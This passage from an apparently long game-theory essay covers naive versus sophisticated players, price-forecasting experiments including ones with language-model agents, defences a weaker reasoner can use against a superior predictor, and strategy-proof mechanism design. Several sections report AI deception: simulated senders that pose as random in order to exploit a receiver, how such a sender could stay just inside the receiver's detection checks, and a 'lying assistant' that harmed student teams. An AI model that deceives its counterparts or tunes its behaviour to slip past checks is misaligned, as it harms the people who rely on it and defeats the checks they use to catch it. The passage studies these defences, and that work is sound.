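Now suppose that a share s of the players is sophisticated, meaning that they predict the average correctly and best-respond to it. The others are naive and choose a number that is too high by e. The average is then

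A = s(c + bA) + (1 − s)(A* + e).

Replacing c with (1 − b)A* and rearranging gives

A − A* = e × (1 − s)/(1 − sb).

The table shows how much of the naive players' error remains in the average.

| Sophisticated share | Complements (b = 0.8) | No interaction (b = 0) | Substitutes (b = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 75% | 63% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% | 36% |
| 75% | 63% | 25% | 16% |
| 90% | 36% | 10% | 6% |

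Suppose half of the players are naive and choose 10 too high. With b at 0.8, the sophisticated half choose 6.7 too high themselves, because that is the best response to a high average, and the average ends up 8.3 too high. With b at −0.8, they choose 2.9 too low, and the average is only 3.6 too high. (Nagel's guessing game has complements, with b at 2/3, so a good guesser there stays well above zero.)

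Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, showed that even a small fraction of naive players can greatly affect the overall result. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), they extended the question to models of the whole economy. The formula assumes a single equilibrium, but Cooper and John (1988) found that strategic complements in such models can produce several, some better for everyone than others.

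As long as b is below 1, the sophisticated players don't amplify the error, in the sense that the average is never further off than it would be if everyone were naive. If the sophisticated half ignored the others and chose A*, half of the error would remain whatever b was. Good predictors therefore correct the market less than players who stick to the equilibrium when actions are complements, and more when they are substitutes.

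### Setting prices after a shock

In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Fehr and Tyran (2007) tested the difference between complements and substitutes with 76 students in Zurich. In groups of four, students set prices for 30 periods and forecast the average price of the other three. The average equilibrium price was 25 for the first 15 periods. Fehr and Tyran then handed out new payoff tables that lowered it to 12.5, and everyone knew that everyone had received them.

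As the others' prices rose, a student's best response rose in ten groups and fell in nine. Fehr and Tyran kept the incentives otherwise the same, including the earnings lost to a given forecasting error. They expected that students might stay too close to the old price or misread the tables, which showed earnings in money terms and so made high prices look more profitable than they were.

| After the change | Complements | Substitutes |
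|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period | 6.6 too high | 1.2 too low |
| Average forecast in the first period | 8.0 too high | 0.9 too high |
| Students choosing exactly the equilibrium price in the first two periods | 23% | 67% |
| Periods with prices significantly away from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

In both games, students set prices close to the best response to their own forecasts, so the slow adjustment with complements came from the forecasts.

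Fehr and Tyran also simulated the two games. When all four players expected the last average price to continue, prices settled in the twelfth period after the change in both games. When one of the four correctly anticipated the other three, prices settled in the third period with substitutes, but not until the eleventh with complements.

This can't be the whole explanation, because no single mix of naive and sophisticated players fits both sets of results. The substitutes groups behaved as if one player in four was naive, while the complements groups behaved as if all players were, at least after the first period. By Fehr and Tyran's measure, 49 per cent of students had rational expectations with substitutes and 26 per cent with complements.

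They think students noticed their mistakes more easily with substitutes. If three of the four players expect the old price, one of them can be off by 17 with substitutes but by only 2 with complements. A mistake of 17 is easy to notice and expensive to repeat. So complements may help a shared mistake persist, because they give sophisticated players a reason to imitate it and naive players little reason to notice it.

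The size of the effect is in some doubt. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that different numbers stood out in the two games' payoff tables. Changing those numbers reduced the difference in initial price adjustment between the games by 59 per cent.

### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, had 78 people forecast prices for 50 periods, in 13 markets of six. The forecasters earned more the closer they came to the actual price, which depended on their average forecast F. Apart from a little random noise, the price was

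- 20/21 × (F + 3) with positive feedback, as in a market for shares
- 20/21 × (123 − F) with negative feedback, as in a market for crops.

In both cases the equilibrium price is 60. Nobody saw these formulas or the other people's forecasts.

With negative feedback, prices swung widely at first and then settled near 60, in most markets well before the tenth period. With positive feedback, people agreed sooner but often on the wrong price. Most people were within 5 per cent of the actual price by the fourth period, while under negative feedback this took until the eighth. Yet in most of the positive-feedback markets the price kept drifting slowly above and below 60, and in two of them it was unclear whether it would settle there.

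Suppose everyone forecasts 70. With positive feedback the price is 69.5, so everyone is nearly right and earns almost the maximum. With negative feedback the price is 50.5, so everyone is off by 19.5 and earns nothing. People in the positive-feedback market have little reason to change their forecasts, even though the price is almost 10 too high.

A forecaster's best response here is to predict the actual price, so b is 20/21 or −20/21. If half the forecasters were sophisticated and the other half made a fixed error, the formula implies that about 95 per cent of the error would remain with positive feedback and 34 per cent with negative feedback. Heemeijer and colleagues did not vary the share of sophisticated forecasters, so their experiment doesn't test these figures directly.

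A minority can do more if it weakens the feedback. In an asset-market experiment by Evans, Hommes and colleagues, prices converged when even a modest share of the forecasters had to look far ahead. Their theory is that distant forecasts affect today's price less, which amounts to lowering b.

### Markets with AI forecasters and traders

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated Heemeijer and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and told the models which kind of feedback they faced. Prices again converged quickly with negative feedback and slowly with positive feedback, although the models' forecasting strategies varied less than people's do.

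Other early results suggested that language models would calm markets. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had models trade an asset in a kind of market where people often produce bubbles. The models generally kept the price near the asset's true value. But in the AI markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), trading tended to be heaviest around the price peak, so heavy trading coincided with the mispricing and did not correct it.

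*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in another positive-feedback market with six forecasters and an equilibrium price of 60. Forecasters had to predict the price two periods ahead, which makes bubbles easier to start. A bubble was defined as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods, and by that standard five of six earlier groups of people had produced one. When all six forecasters used the same model, bubbles always formed with Qwen3-14B, o3-mini and two others, while the price stayed at or very near 60 with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini.

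Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of them had produced bubbles in markets of their own, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini were among the four that had not. Bubbles still formed in about half of the 50 runs. Prices rose higher than they could have if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had both kept forecasting 60, so at least one of them must have forecast a higher price.

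No people took part in any of these markets. Cominelli, Rho and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in hybrid financial markets*, did mix people with machines, but most of the machines were simple programs that imitated inexperienced traders. Each market had eight traders, of which none, four or seven were machines, and bubbles were larger in the markets with more machines. However, only three markets were all-human, and participants knew how many machines they faced, which can itself change how people trade. Cominelli and colleagues also cite research in which no bubbles formed when programs traded at the asset's true value. Those programs are committed to trading at that value, as the stubborn player is to choosing A*, but a machine that predicts people well and maximises its own earnings is not.

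### When one player can move the average

In a market of six, each person's forecast counts for a sixth of the average. Suppose the last price in Heemeijer and colleagues' positive-feedback market was 70, and five people always predict that the next price will equal the last one. The sixth forecaster could do the same, predict each price exactly, or always predict 60. Without noise, the results are as follows.

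| Sixth forecaster | Next price | Periods until half the error is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last price | 69.5 | 15 |
| Predicts the price exactly | 69.4 | 12 |
| Always says 60 | 67.9 | 3 |

A single stubborn forecaster among six can correct this market quickly, because the other five lower their forecasts as the price falls. But anyone whose forecast misses the price by more than 7 earns nothing, so the stubborn forecaster earns nothing in the first period and only about a fifth of the maximum in the second. The perfect predictor earns the maximum every period but barely helps correct the price.

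Saxena and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they put one Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini both forecast 60 at first, but switched to following the trend when those forecasts earned too little. Every market still had a bubble, but its shape depended on the sixth agent.

| Sixth agent | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak price | Sixth agent's earnings per period | Qwen agents' earnings per period |
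|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 | 406 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 | 388 |

GPT-5 Mini's forecasts moved gradually from 60 towards the trend, which slowed the bubble, but the model earned less than the agents around it. Gemini 3 Flash soon began predicting the other agents' forecasts and basing its own on them. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles rose slightly faster and burst much sooner. It also had an unfair advantage because it sometimes used the price formula, which nobody had given it and which it had probably learned from descriptions of the original experiment.

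Prices were more volatile with Gemini 3 Flash than with six Qwen agents, which should be impossible under the simple formula. The formula treats naive players' choices as fixed, but the Qwen agents extrapolated from recent prices. A forecaster who anticipates the trend makes it steeper, and the others may then extrapolate from the steeper trend.

The agents in this experiment earned money only for accuracy, so they gained nothing from a high price itself. A trader who owns the asset does profit from a high price, and may start a bubble on purpose. In a 1990 model by De Long and colleagues, some traders buy whenever the price has risen. Rational speculators who receive good news buy more than the news justifies, because the higher price will attract these trend-followers, and then sell to them. But *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2012)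 presents a more general model, in which rational speculators can either destabilize prices, as in the 1990 model, or make them more stable.

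## What can a weaker reasoner do against a superior predictor?

A person who can't out-think a predictor can still limit what it gains from her. She can choose at random, follow a learning rule that is hard to exploit, copy the predictor, or stop cooperating when its behaviour looks wrong. None of these defences requires her to reason as deeply as the predictor, but each has a drawback and most work only in certain games.

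### Tossing a coin

Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies for a stake of 1 point, and Ben wins if the sides match. If Ann tosses her coin instead of choosing a side, Ben matches it half the time whatever he shows, and both average 0. Knowing everything about her up to the moment of the toss won't help him. Tossing the coin is Ann's minimax strategy, and 0 is the value of the game, which is both the highest average Ann can guarantee herself and the lowest Ben can hold her to.

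The best odds for a random choice aren't always even. In the game that Duffy and colleagues used, a student should have chosen up two-thirds of the time, which she could have done by rolling a die and choosing up on 1 to 4.

People who try to choose randomly without a coin or a die leave patterns, and small programs use those patterns to beat most of them at rock-paper-scissors. The randomizing device must also be one that Ben can't observe or predict.

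The coin stops Ann from winning as well as losing, so she averages 0 even if Ben shows heads every time. She gives up more by playing a minimax strategy in games where both players can gain, because it guards against an opponent who would hurt her however much he hurt himself. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the minimax strategy is to defect in every round, which guarantees 1 point a round, but steady cooperation with a willing partner would earn 3. In a Cournot market, a firm can't guarantee itself any profit, because a rival can always flood the market.

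### Hiding a pattern from a longer memory

Suppose Ann can toss coins only before the game starts, perhaps because she has to memorise her moves. Ben then needs enough memory to work out her pattern. Ben-Porath studied how much memory a player needs in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991).

In Ben-Porath's model, each player picks a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and that state and the opponent's move determine the next state. The players may pick their machines at random, and neither sees the other's choice. The machines then play for ever, and what counts is the average payoff per round. Ann's machine has n states and Ben's has Q(n), which is at least n. Ben-Porath proves that if

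ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n grows,

the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round in which both players can randomise freely. Ben therefore gains almost nothing from having n² states, or n¹⁰, once n is large enough. But if he has at least n times as many states as there are machines for Ann to choose from, he can identify her machine from its moves and best-respond to it from then on. In matching pennies, she would lose almost every round.

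Ann's defence is to toss n coins in advance and play the results in order, over and over. Suppose n is 100 and Ben's machine has 1,000 states. Each time her sequence restarts, the state his machine is in determines how it will guess from there. From any given state, the chance of guessing at least 75 of the 100 tosses correctly is about 1 in 3.5 million. The chance that the machine could guess that many correctly from at least one of its 1,000 states is therefore at most about 1 in 3,500, however long the game lasts.

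Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that to predict Ann's moves almost perfectly in any zero-sum game, Ben needs a number of states that grows roughly like aⁿ, where a is the number of actions open to whichever player has fewer. In matching pennies, that is 2ⁿ. Ben's advantage builds up before that point, and with 1.999ⁿ states he already wins nearly every round. He also needs time, and one conjecture is that Ann keeps the full value of the game, even against unlimited memory, if the number of rounds is small compared with n log n.

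These results are less reassuring than they sound, because even a small memory gives a computer a huge number of possible states. With 100 bits, it has 2¹⁰⁰. Ben can store Ann's 100 tosses in 100 bits and keep his place with a few more, so a memorised sequence protects her from an AI system only until it starts to repeat.

Lehrer's 1988 result measures memory by how many past rounds a player can take into account. Ben-Porath reports the same condition for this measure: if Ann recalls n rounds and Ben recalls Q(n), Ben gains almost nothing in the long run when ln Q(n) / n approaches 0. Measured this way, a small memory gives much more protection. A table that lists Ann's next move after every possible run of her last ten moves has 1,024 entries, and it can produce a cycle of 1,024 moves in which no run of ten occurs twice. Ben has to look back more than 1,000 rounds to see the cycle repeat.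 A program could easily follow such a table, but few people could. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) gives a formula for what each side can expect, based on its own recall, the opponent's recall and the length of the game.

If Ann can randomise afresh in every round, a longer memory may not help Ben. *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes Press and Dyson's finding that remembering more than the opponent gives no strategic edge in a repeated game. But that finding assumes the opponent's strategy is fixed, and Ben may still need a long record to discover Ann's strategy.

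### Learning without regret

Ann may want a rule that profits from Ben's habits while limiting how much he can exploit her. Computer scientists judge learning rules by their regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given the opponent's actual moves. With a no-regret rule, average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game, such a rule guarantees Ann at least the value of the game in the long run, as flipping a coin does, and it earns her more if Ben is predictable.

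*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that if Ben knows Ann follows such a rule, he can get at least close to a Stackelberg leader's payoff, provided that she has no action she could always do without. He plays the leader's strategy, adjusted slightly to avoid ties, and she learns to respond to it.

Ben can get more against some rules. The following game is an example from Deng and colleagues, with one number filled in. Ben's payoff comes first.

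| | Ann plays left | Ann plays middle | Ann plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Ben plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Ben wants Ann to play right while he plays bottom. As a leader he can't get this, because if he commits to bottom more than half the time, her best response is middle, and he loses 2. If he plays bottom half the time or less, he averages no more than 0.

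Suppose instead that Ann always plays the action that would have earned her the most so far, and chooses left in a tie. Ben plays top for 50 rounds and then bottom for 50.

| Rounds | Ben | Ann | Ben's earnings | Ann's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | Top | Left | 0 | 5 |
| 51 to 56 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −6 |
| 57 to 100 | Bottom | Right | 88 | 0 |

Middle would now be better for Ann than right, but it did so badly in the first half that its total doesn't catch up until the last round. Ben averages 0.88 points a round, compared with 0 for a leader.

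By the usual measure, Ann's regret is only 1 point over 100 rounds, because she earned −1 and the best single action would have earned 0. But in the 44 rounds when she played right, middle would have earned her 44 points. Swap regret counts such mistakes. To calculate it, we take each action Ann used, find the most she could have gained by replacing it with one other action every time, and add up these gains. She could have gained 44 by replacing right and 1 by replacing left, so her swap regret is 45.

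If Ann uses a no-swap-regret rule, which makes her average swap regret shrink towards zero, Ben can't average noticeably more than the leader's payoff in the long run. Suppose she often played right. Because she has almost no swap regret, right was almost a best response to the mixture of moves Ben made in those rounds. A leader could have got the same response by committing to that mixture, so Ben can't have averaged noticeably more in those rounds than a leader could. The same applies to every other action she used often.

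Ann's rule in this example is too simple to be no-regret in every game, but Ben's plan also works against popular no-regret rules such as Multiplicative Weights, which choose at random but strongly favour whatever has done best so far. Ordinary no-regret rules are safe from this exploitation in zero-sum games and in games where Ann has only two actions. With two actions, Ann can only replace the first with the second, the second with the first, or both, and the regret for replacing both is the sum of the other two regrets.

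*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that if Ann's learning rule lacks the no-swap-regret property, there is a game in which Ben can earn substantially more than a leader would. The game in the proof is unusual because it gives Ben 2ᴺ actions when Ann has N.

A no-swap-regret rule still leaves Ann as a follower. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) points out that Ben's best long-run reply to such a rule is to play the leader's strategy in every round. In a Cournot market, Ann would then earn less than if both firms chose at once. The rule would at least have protected her from the cycle of outputs that one person used to outdo a leader in the experiment by Dürsch and colleagues.

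Ben may not adopt a no-swap-regret rule, even if Ann uses one. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that he can secure the leader's payoff by abandoning such a rule while she keeps hers. His position is weaker against several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which he earns less than he would as a leader whose followers play a Nash equilibrium.

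The protection can also take effect too late. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), Ben's payoff may fall to the leader's level very slowly, and the protection requires stronger conditions in games with private information or several moves in sequence.

Regret is also a poor guide to cooperation, because it is measured with Ben's moves held fixed. If Ben copies Ann's last move in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, she does best by cooperating. But against the moves he made, defecting would always have earned her more, so a no-regret rule leads her to defect.

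### Copying the opponent

In the same Cournot experiment, people failed to exploit a program that copied whichever output had earned more. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) proved in *Unbeatable imitation* that such a rule is hard to beat in many symmetric two-player games, where both players have the same options and payoffs. Under their "imitate-if-better" rule, Ann copies Ben's last action if he earned more than she did, and otherwise repeats her own.

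The exception is any game in which the difference between the players' payoffs has the structure of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Ann starts with rock and Ben plays paper. She copies his paper in the next round, so he plays scissors. She then copies his scissors, so he plays rock, and he can keep winning this way. Duersch and colleagues call this a money pump and prove that an imitator can be exploited by one only in games of this type. It cannot happen in Cournot duopoly, price competition, public goods games or any symmetric game with two actions.

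In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Ben can go 5 points ahead by defecting once while Ann cooperates. She then copies him and defects, so his lead can't grow. If he keeps defecting, they earn 1 point each, and if he cooperates, she earns more than he does and has no reason to change.

But she also never cooperates again, even if Ben defected by accident and cooperates from then on. Imitation limits how far she can fall behind him, but it doesn't limit how much they can both lose.

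### Refusing an opponent who doesn't fit

Another defence is to cooperate normally and watch for signs of deception. In the ultimatum game that Alon and colleagues simulated, the receiver accepted poor offers because it mistook a deceptive sender for a random one. It compared how well the types of sender it could model fitted the offers, but never checked whether any of them fitted well.

Alon and colleagues therefore add two checks. In each round, the receiver extends 200 simulated games against each type of sender it can imagine. The first check compresses the simulated and real offers with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive offers shrink more than varied ones, so the receiver can tell whether the real sequence is unusually repetitive or varied for that type. The second check compares the receiver's total earnings with the simulated totals. If the real game falls outside the middle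 range on either check, the receiver rules that type out for good. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops trying to predict the sender and refuses all further offers. In a zero-sum game, it switches to its minimax strategy instead.

The check on earnings can detect non-random offers that the receiver's ordinary updating misses. A random sender could make any sequence of offers, but most sequences have similar totals. Its offers average 0.5, so 12 of them should total about 6, and only about 3 per cent of totals are below 4. An offer of 0.5 followed by eleven offers of 0.1 totals only 1.6.

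In the simulations, deceptive senders still tried to look like random ones, but they had to vary their offers and include enough good ones to keep the receiver's total plausible. With one choice of limits, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. A sender that insisted on keeping at least half of the money pretended to be random only when the limits were loose, because otherwise it would have had to offer too much. A sender willing to keep as little as 0.1 pretended for as long as this was profitable, then triggered the refusal.

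Refusing every offer also costs the receiver money, so the threat of refusal is mainly a deterrent. It works here because the sender can predict what will trigger a refusal. A sender who couldn't might trigger one by accident, and both players would then earn nothing for the rest of the game. Similarly, a driver in Chicken who is sure to go straight depends on the stronger player foreseeing it.

The same foresight lets the sender stay just inside the limits. Alon and colleagues assume the sender knows exactly how the checks work and can simulate them before making an offer. It can probably pass the first check cheaply by mixing different low offers. The second check is harder to get around, because the sender has to pay the receiver roughly what an honest sender might have paid.

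The main drawback of these checks is false alarms. If a check accepts the middle 80 per cent of simulated games, it wrongly rejects a random sender a fifth of the time. The risk grows over 12 rounds because the receiver never reconsiders a type it has ruled out. In the simulations, strict limits reduced the receiver's earnings from random senders. Some limits cut its earnings from a deceiver by more than half, compared with no checks. No single setting was best against the random sender and both deceivers.

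Suppose a receiver without checks averages 0.5 a round with honest senders and 0.1 with deceivers. If checks raise its average with deceivers to 0.3, but false alarms lower its average with honest senders to 0.4, the checks are worthwhile only if more than a third of senders are deceivers. The receiver can estimate the false alarms from its models of honest senders, but it has no model of a deceiver from which to estimate how many it will catch. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the all-or-nothing verdict with a degree of confidence, and note that players who can communicate could give a warning instead of refusing permanently.

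In the zero-sum game, the checks also protect the bluffer, which would otherwise lose 2 points a round to an opponent that reasons one level deeper. The players don't see their payoffs until the end, so only the check on moves can help. It detects that the opponent is behaving unlike anyone the bluffer can model. The bluffer then falls back on its minimax strategy, which in this game means playing honestly, and both sides average 0.

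All of these receivers were simulated, and their models of honest opponents were exact. A person has only a rough idea of how an honest AI system behaves, so she would have to accept more false alarms or set looser limits. A check on earnings also works only after losses have built up. Similarly, the student teams' trust in their lying assistant fell only after significant harm.

### Choosing a defence

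| Defence | What Ann needs | What it limits | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin or die | Her own payoffs and a device Ben can't predict | Ben's average in a zero-sum game | Profit from Ben's mistakes, and often shared gains |
| Sequence drawn in advance | Her own payoffs and a way to store the sequence | The same, until Ben has learned the sequence | The same |
| No-regret rule | Her payoff after each round | The same, in the long run | Early losses and some cooperation, and outside zero-sum games Ben may earn more than a leader |
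| No-swap-regret rule | Her payoff after each round | Ben's average, to a leader's payoff in the long run | Early losses and some cooperation |
| Imitation | Ben's last action and payoff, in a symmetric game | Ben's lead over her, except in games like rock-paper-scissors | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma once Ben has defected |
| Checks and refusal | Good models of honest opponents, and a threat Ben knows about | What Ben can gain by pretending | Everything she would have earned after a false alarm |

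None of these methods requires Ann to know how deeply Ben reasons. If she knows nothing about him and his gain is her loss, choosing by coin flip is enough. If they could both gain by working together, checks let her cooperate with an honest partner and withdraw from a dishonest one, but only if she already knows how honest partners behave.

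## Can the rules of a game protect people who reason less deeply?

The people who design an auction or a school admissions system can protect weaker reasoners from stronger ones by using strategy-proof rules. Under these rules, participants can do no better than report their true preferences, whatever the others do, so they gain nothing by predicting each other. This protection works as long as participants realise that honesty is safe and whoever runs the system follows the rules.

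### Why prediction is useless in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a lamp is worth $10 to Ann. The table shows what she gains from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Ann bids $8 | Ann bids $10 | Ann bids $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| $9 | 0 | $1 | $1 |
| $11 | 0 | 0 | −$1 |

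Ann's bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays. If she bids less than the $10 the lamp is worth to her, she can only miss a good price, and if she bids more, she can only win at a bad one. So she doesn't need to predict the other bids. Ben gains nothing by predicting hers either, because his best bid is what the lamp is worth to him.

If winners paid their own bids, predicting other people's bids would be valuable. If Ben valued the lamp at $12 and foresaw that Ann would bid $7, he could win by bidding just above $7. By contrast, strategy-proof rules make spying on other players a waste of effort, as Li (2017) notes in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*.

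### Losing a school place to a better strategist

Many American school districts have assigned places by the Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance. Each school first considers only the students who ranked it first, and admits them in order of priority. These admissions are final. Schools with seats left then consider the remaining students who ranked them second, and so on.

Suppose three schools have one seat each. Ann and Ben both prefer North to East and East to South, while Cara wants North most and East least. Cara has the highest priority at North, and Ann has priority over Ben at every school. If all three rank the schools honestly, Cara gets North, Ann gets East and Ben gets South.

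But Ben may foresee that Cara will take North. He can then rank East first and get in immediately. By the time East considers Ann, its only seat is taken, and she ends up at South despite her priority.

Deferred acceptance, an algorithm that Gale and Shapley published in 1962, prevents this by keeping every admission provisional until the end. Students apply to their first choice, and each school holds its highest-priority applicant. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school drops the student it is holding if someone with higher priority applies. Here, East holds Ben at first. North rejects Ann, she applies to East, and East drops Ben for her.

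| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism, everyone honest | East | South | North |
| Boston mechanism, Ben ranks East first | South | East | North |
| Deferred acceptance, whatever Ben ranks first | East | South | North |

Under the Boston mechanism, Ann could have protected herself by ranking East first too. But if Cara had then changed her mind about North, Ann would have given up a seat at her favourite school. Under deferred acceptance, ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy for students, so Ann doesn't have to guess how other students will rank them.

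Pathak and Sönmez proved a general version of this in 2008. In their model, some students rank schools honestly and the strategic ones best-respond. The Boston mechanism's equilibria are the same as if every honest student had lower priority than all the strategic students at each school she didn't rank first. Strategic students do at least as well in their best equilibrium as under deferred acceptance. They also have no reason to share their knowledge, because if an honest student learns to strategise, she does at least as well as before and the other strategic students do no better.

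Boston used the mechanism from 1999 to 2005. A well-informed parents' group advised its members either to rank an undersubscribed school first or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. Nearly a fifth of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two, and 27 per cent of those got no place at any school on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues showed that many unassigned students could have got into one of their listed schools by ranking them differently. Fairness to such families was a critical argument in the city's decision to adopt deferred acceptance, which the leader of the parents' group opposed.

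However, honest students do not always lose from the Boston mechanism. Pathak and Sönmez assume that each school ranks all students in a strict order, whereas real districts often put many students in the same priority group. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, proved that in large markets of this kind, many honest students prefer the Boston mechanism and many prefer deferred acceptance, and the same is true of strategic students. Some groups may even benefit from being known to be honest, presumably because rivals then avoid the schools those groups will rank first.

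### Does everyone gain from a strategy-proof rule?

Basteck and Mantovani (2018), in *Cognitive ability and games of school choice*, compared the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance in the laboratory. Under the Boston mechanism, participants with lower cognitive ability earned less and were more likely to end up at the worst school. Deferred acceptance reduced the gap in earnings and spread abilities more evenly across schools. But average earnings were higher under the Boston mechanism.

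One possible reason is that the Boston mechanism lets people show how much they want a place. Suppose all three students prefer North to East to South, and a lottery decides priority. Ann and Ben value the schools at 9, 3 and 0, and Cara values them at 7, 5 and 0. Under deferred acceptance, each student has an equal chance of each school, which is worth an average of 4 to each of them. Under the Boston mechanism, Cara can rank East first and get it for certain, which is worth 5 to her. Ann and Ben then each have an even chance of North or South, which is worth an average of 4.5. All three are better off, but only because Cara predicted that Ann and Ben would rank North first.

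For cases like this, Basteck and Mantovani suggest in *Aiding Applicants* that it may be better to help people use the Boston mechanism than to abolish it. But *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* found that deferred acceptance with a single lottery gave students higher average welfare than the Boston mechanism. About 8 per cent of students under the Boston mechanism applied to a school other than their favourite. Students from disadvantaged backgrounds would benefit most from a switch to deferred acceptance.

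### Missing a dominant strategy

A dominant strategy protects only people who use it. The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new American doctors to hospitals, uses a form of deferred acceptance. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Rees-Jones in which a notable share of applicants submitted rankings that didn't match their preferences, despite the high stakes. An applicant who leaves out her favourite hospital because she expects a rejection gives up her chance there and gains nothing.

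Li tested whether people make fewer such mistakes when they face one simple choice at a time. The 144 participants, in groups of four, bid for a cash prize. Some groups used second-price auctions, and others used clock auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, who pays the price at which the last rival quit. In both formats, a bidder's dominant strategy is to go up to what the prize is worth to her and no further.

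In another game, players got four cash prizes worth up to $1.25 in order of a random priority score. Some groups submitted ranked lists in advance, and others took turns to pick. Everyone could see what each prize was worth, so the right list simply ran from the largest to the smallest. (Deferred acceptance works the same way when every school has the same priority order.)

| | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Rising clock or taking turns |
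|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, average error in the second-highest bid | 1 to 5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6 to 10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prizes, games without the dominant-strategy outcome | 1 to 5 | 43% | 8% |
| | 6 to 10 | 29% | 7% |

The errors with sealed bids were large compared with the profit of only about $4 that a winner could expect from bidding correctly. Practice helped, but after five rounds the sealed bidders still did worse than beginners in a clock auction.

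To explain the difference, Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where any other strategy would depart from it, the worst possible result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. Rules that give everyone such a strategy are obviously strategy-proof.

The clock auction passes this test. If the price of Ann's lamp is $6, quitting gives her nothing, while staying until $10 can't lose her money. The sealed-bid auction fails because bidding $11 might win the lamp for $2, while bidding $10 might win nothing. A $10 bid would also have won whenever an $11 bid won the lamp for $2, but Ann can see this only by comparing the two bids for each thing her rivals might do. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person can recognise it as dominant without such case-by-case comparison.

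This difficulty is separate from depth of reasoning, because people bid wrongly in second-price auctions even though these auctions require no steps of "I think that you think". Bidders in Li's clock auctions could also see how many rivals remained, which may account for some of the improvement.

Designers can't always make it obvious that a rule is strategy-proof. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski showed that for some school priorities, no obviously strategy-proof procedure gives the same results as deferred acceptance.

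### Rules that require only one step

Strategy-proofness can also rule out a lot of useful trade. Suppose someone owns a painting that one other person might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. If trade is voluntary and nobody else adds or takes money, the only strategy-proof rule is to set a price in advance, without using what either of them knows, and let each accept or refuse it.

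Börgers and Li (2019), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, relax this requirement. They allow rules under which a player may need to estimate what other players want and assume they are rational, but never has to consider what they believe. One example is a price cap, where the owner names any price up to the cap and the buyer accepts or refuses.

Suppose the painting is worth 30 to the owner, who thinks it is equally likely to be worth anything from 40 to 80 to the buyer. At a fixed price of 70, the chance of a sale is 25 per cent. If 70 is only a cap, the owner's best asking price is 55, which raises the chance to 62.5 per cent. The owner needs one step of reasoning and the buyer needs none. If both had to name a price at the same time, each would have to predict the other's prediction, potentially without end.

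A price cap still rewards prediction. An owner who knows that the painting is worth 60 to the buyer can ask for 60 and take the whole gain from the sale. But however well the owner predicts, a buyer protected by a cap of 70 never does worse than with a fixed price of 70, because the owner can't ask for more than that.

People may be honest even when honesty is not a dominant strategy. Featherstone and Niederle (2016), in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, found that people also told the truth under the Boston mechanism when honesty was an equilibrium. To rely on this, a designer must know enough about the participants to be sure that honesty is an equilibrium. A designer who knows nothing about participants' beliefs needs rules that work whatever those beliefs are. Bergemann and Morris (2005) showed that such rules can achieve only what strategy-proof rules can when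 each person knows what an outcome is worth to her and the designer can set payments freely.

Other economists have designed rules for level-k players. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano showed in 2019 that if such a rule has to work no matter what non-reasoners do, it must meet almost the same condition as a rule for players in equilibrium. Crawford found that in trade between one buyer and one seller, a designer can sometimes do better by exploiting level-k players' predictable mistakes. To do this, the designer needs a good estimate of the players' levels, which is hard to get when the same person's level varies from game to game.

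### Impossible combinations and collusion

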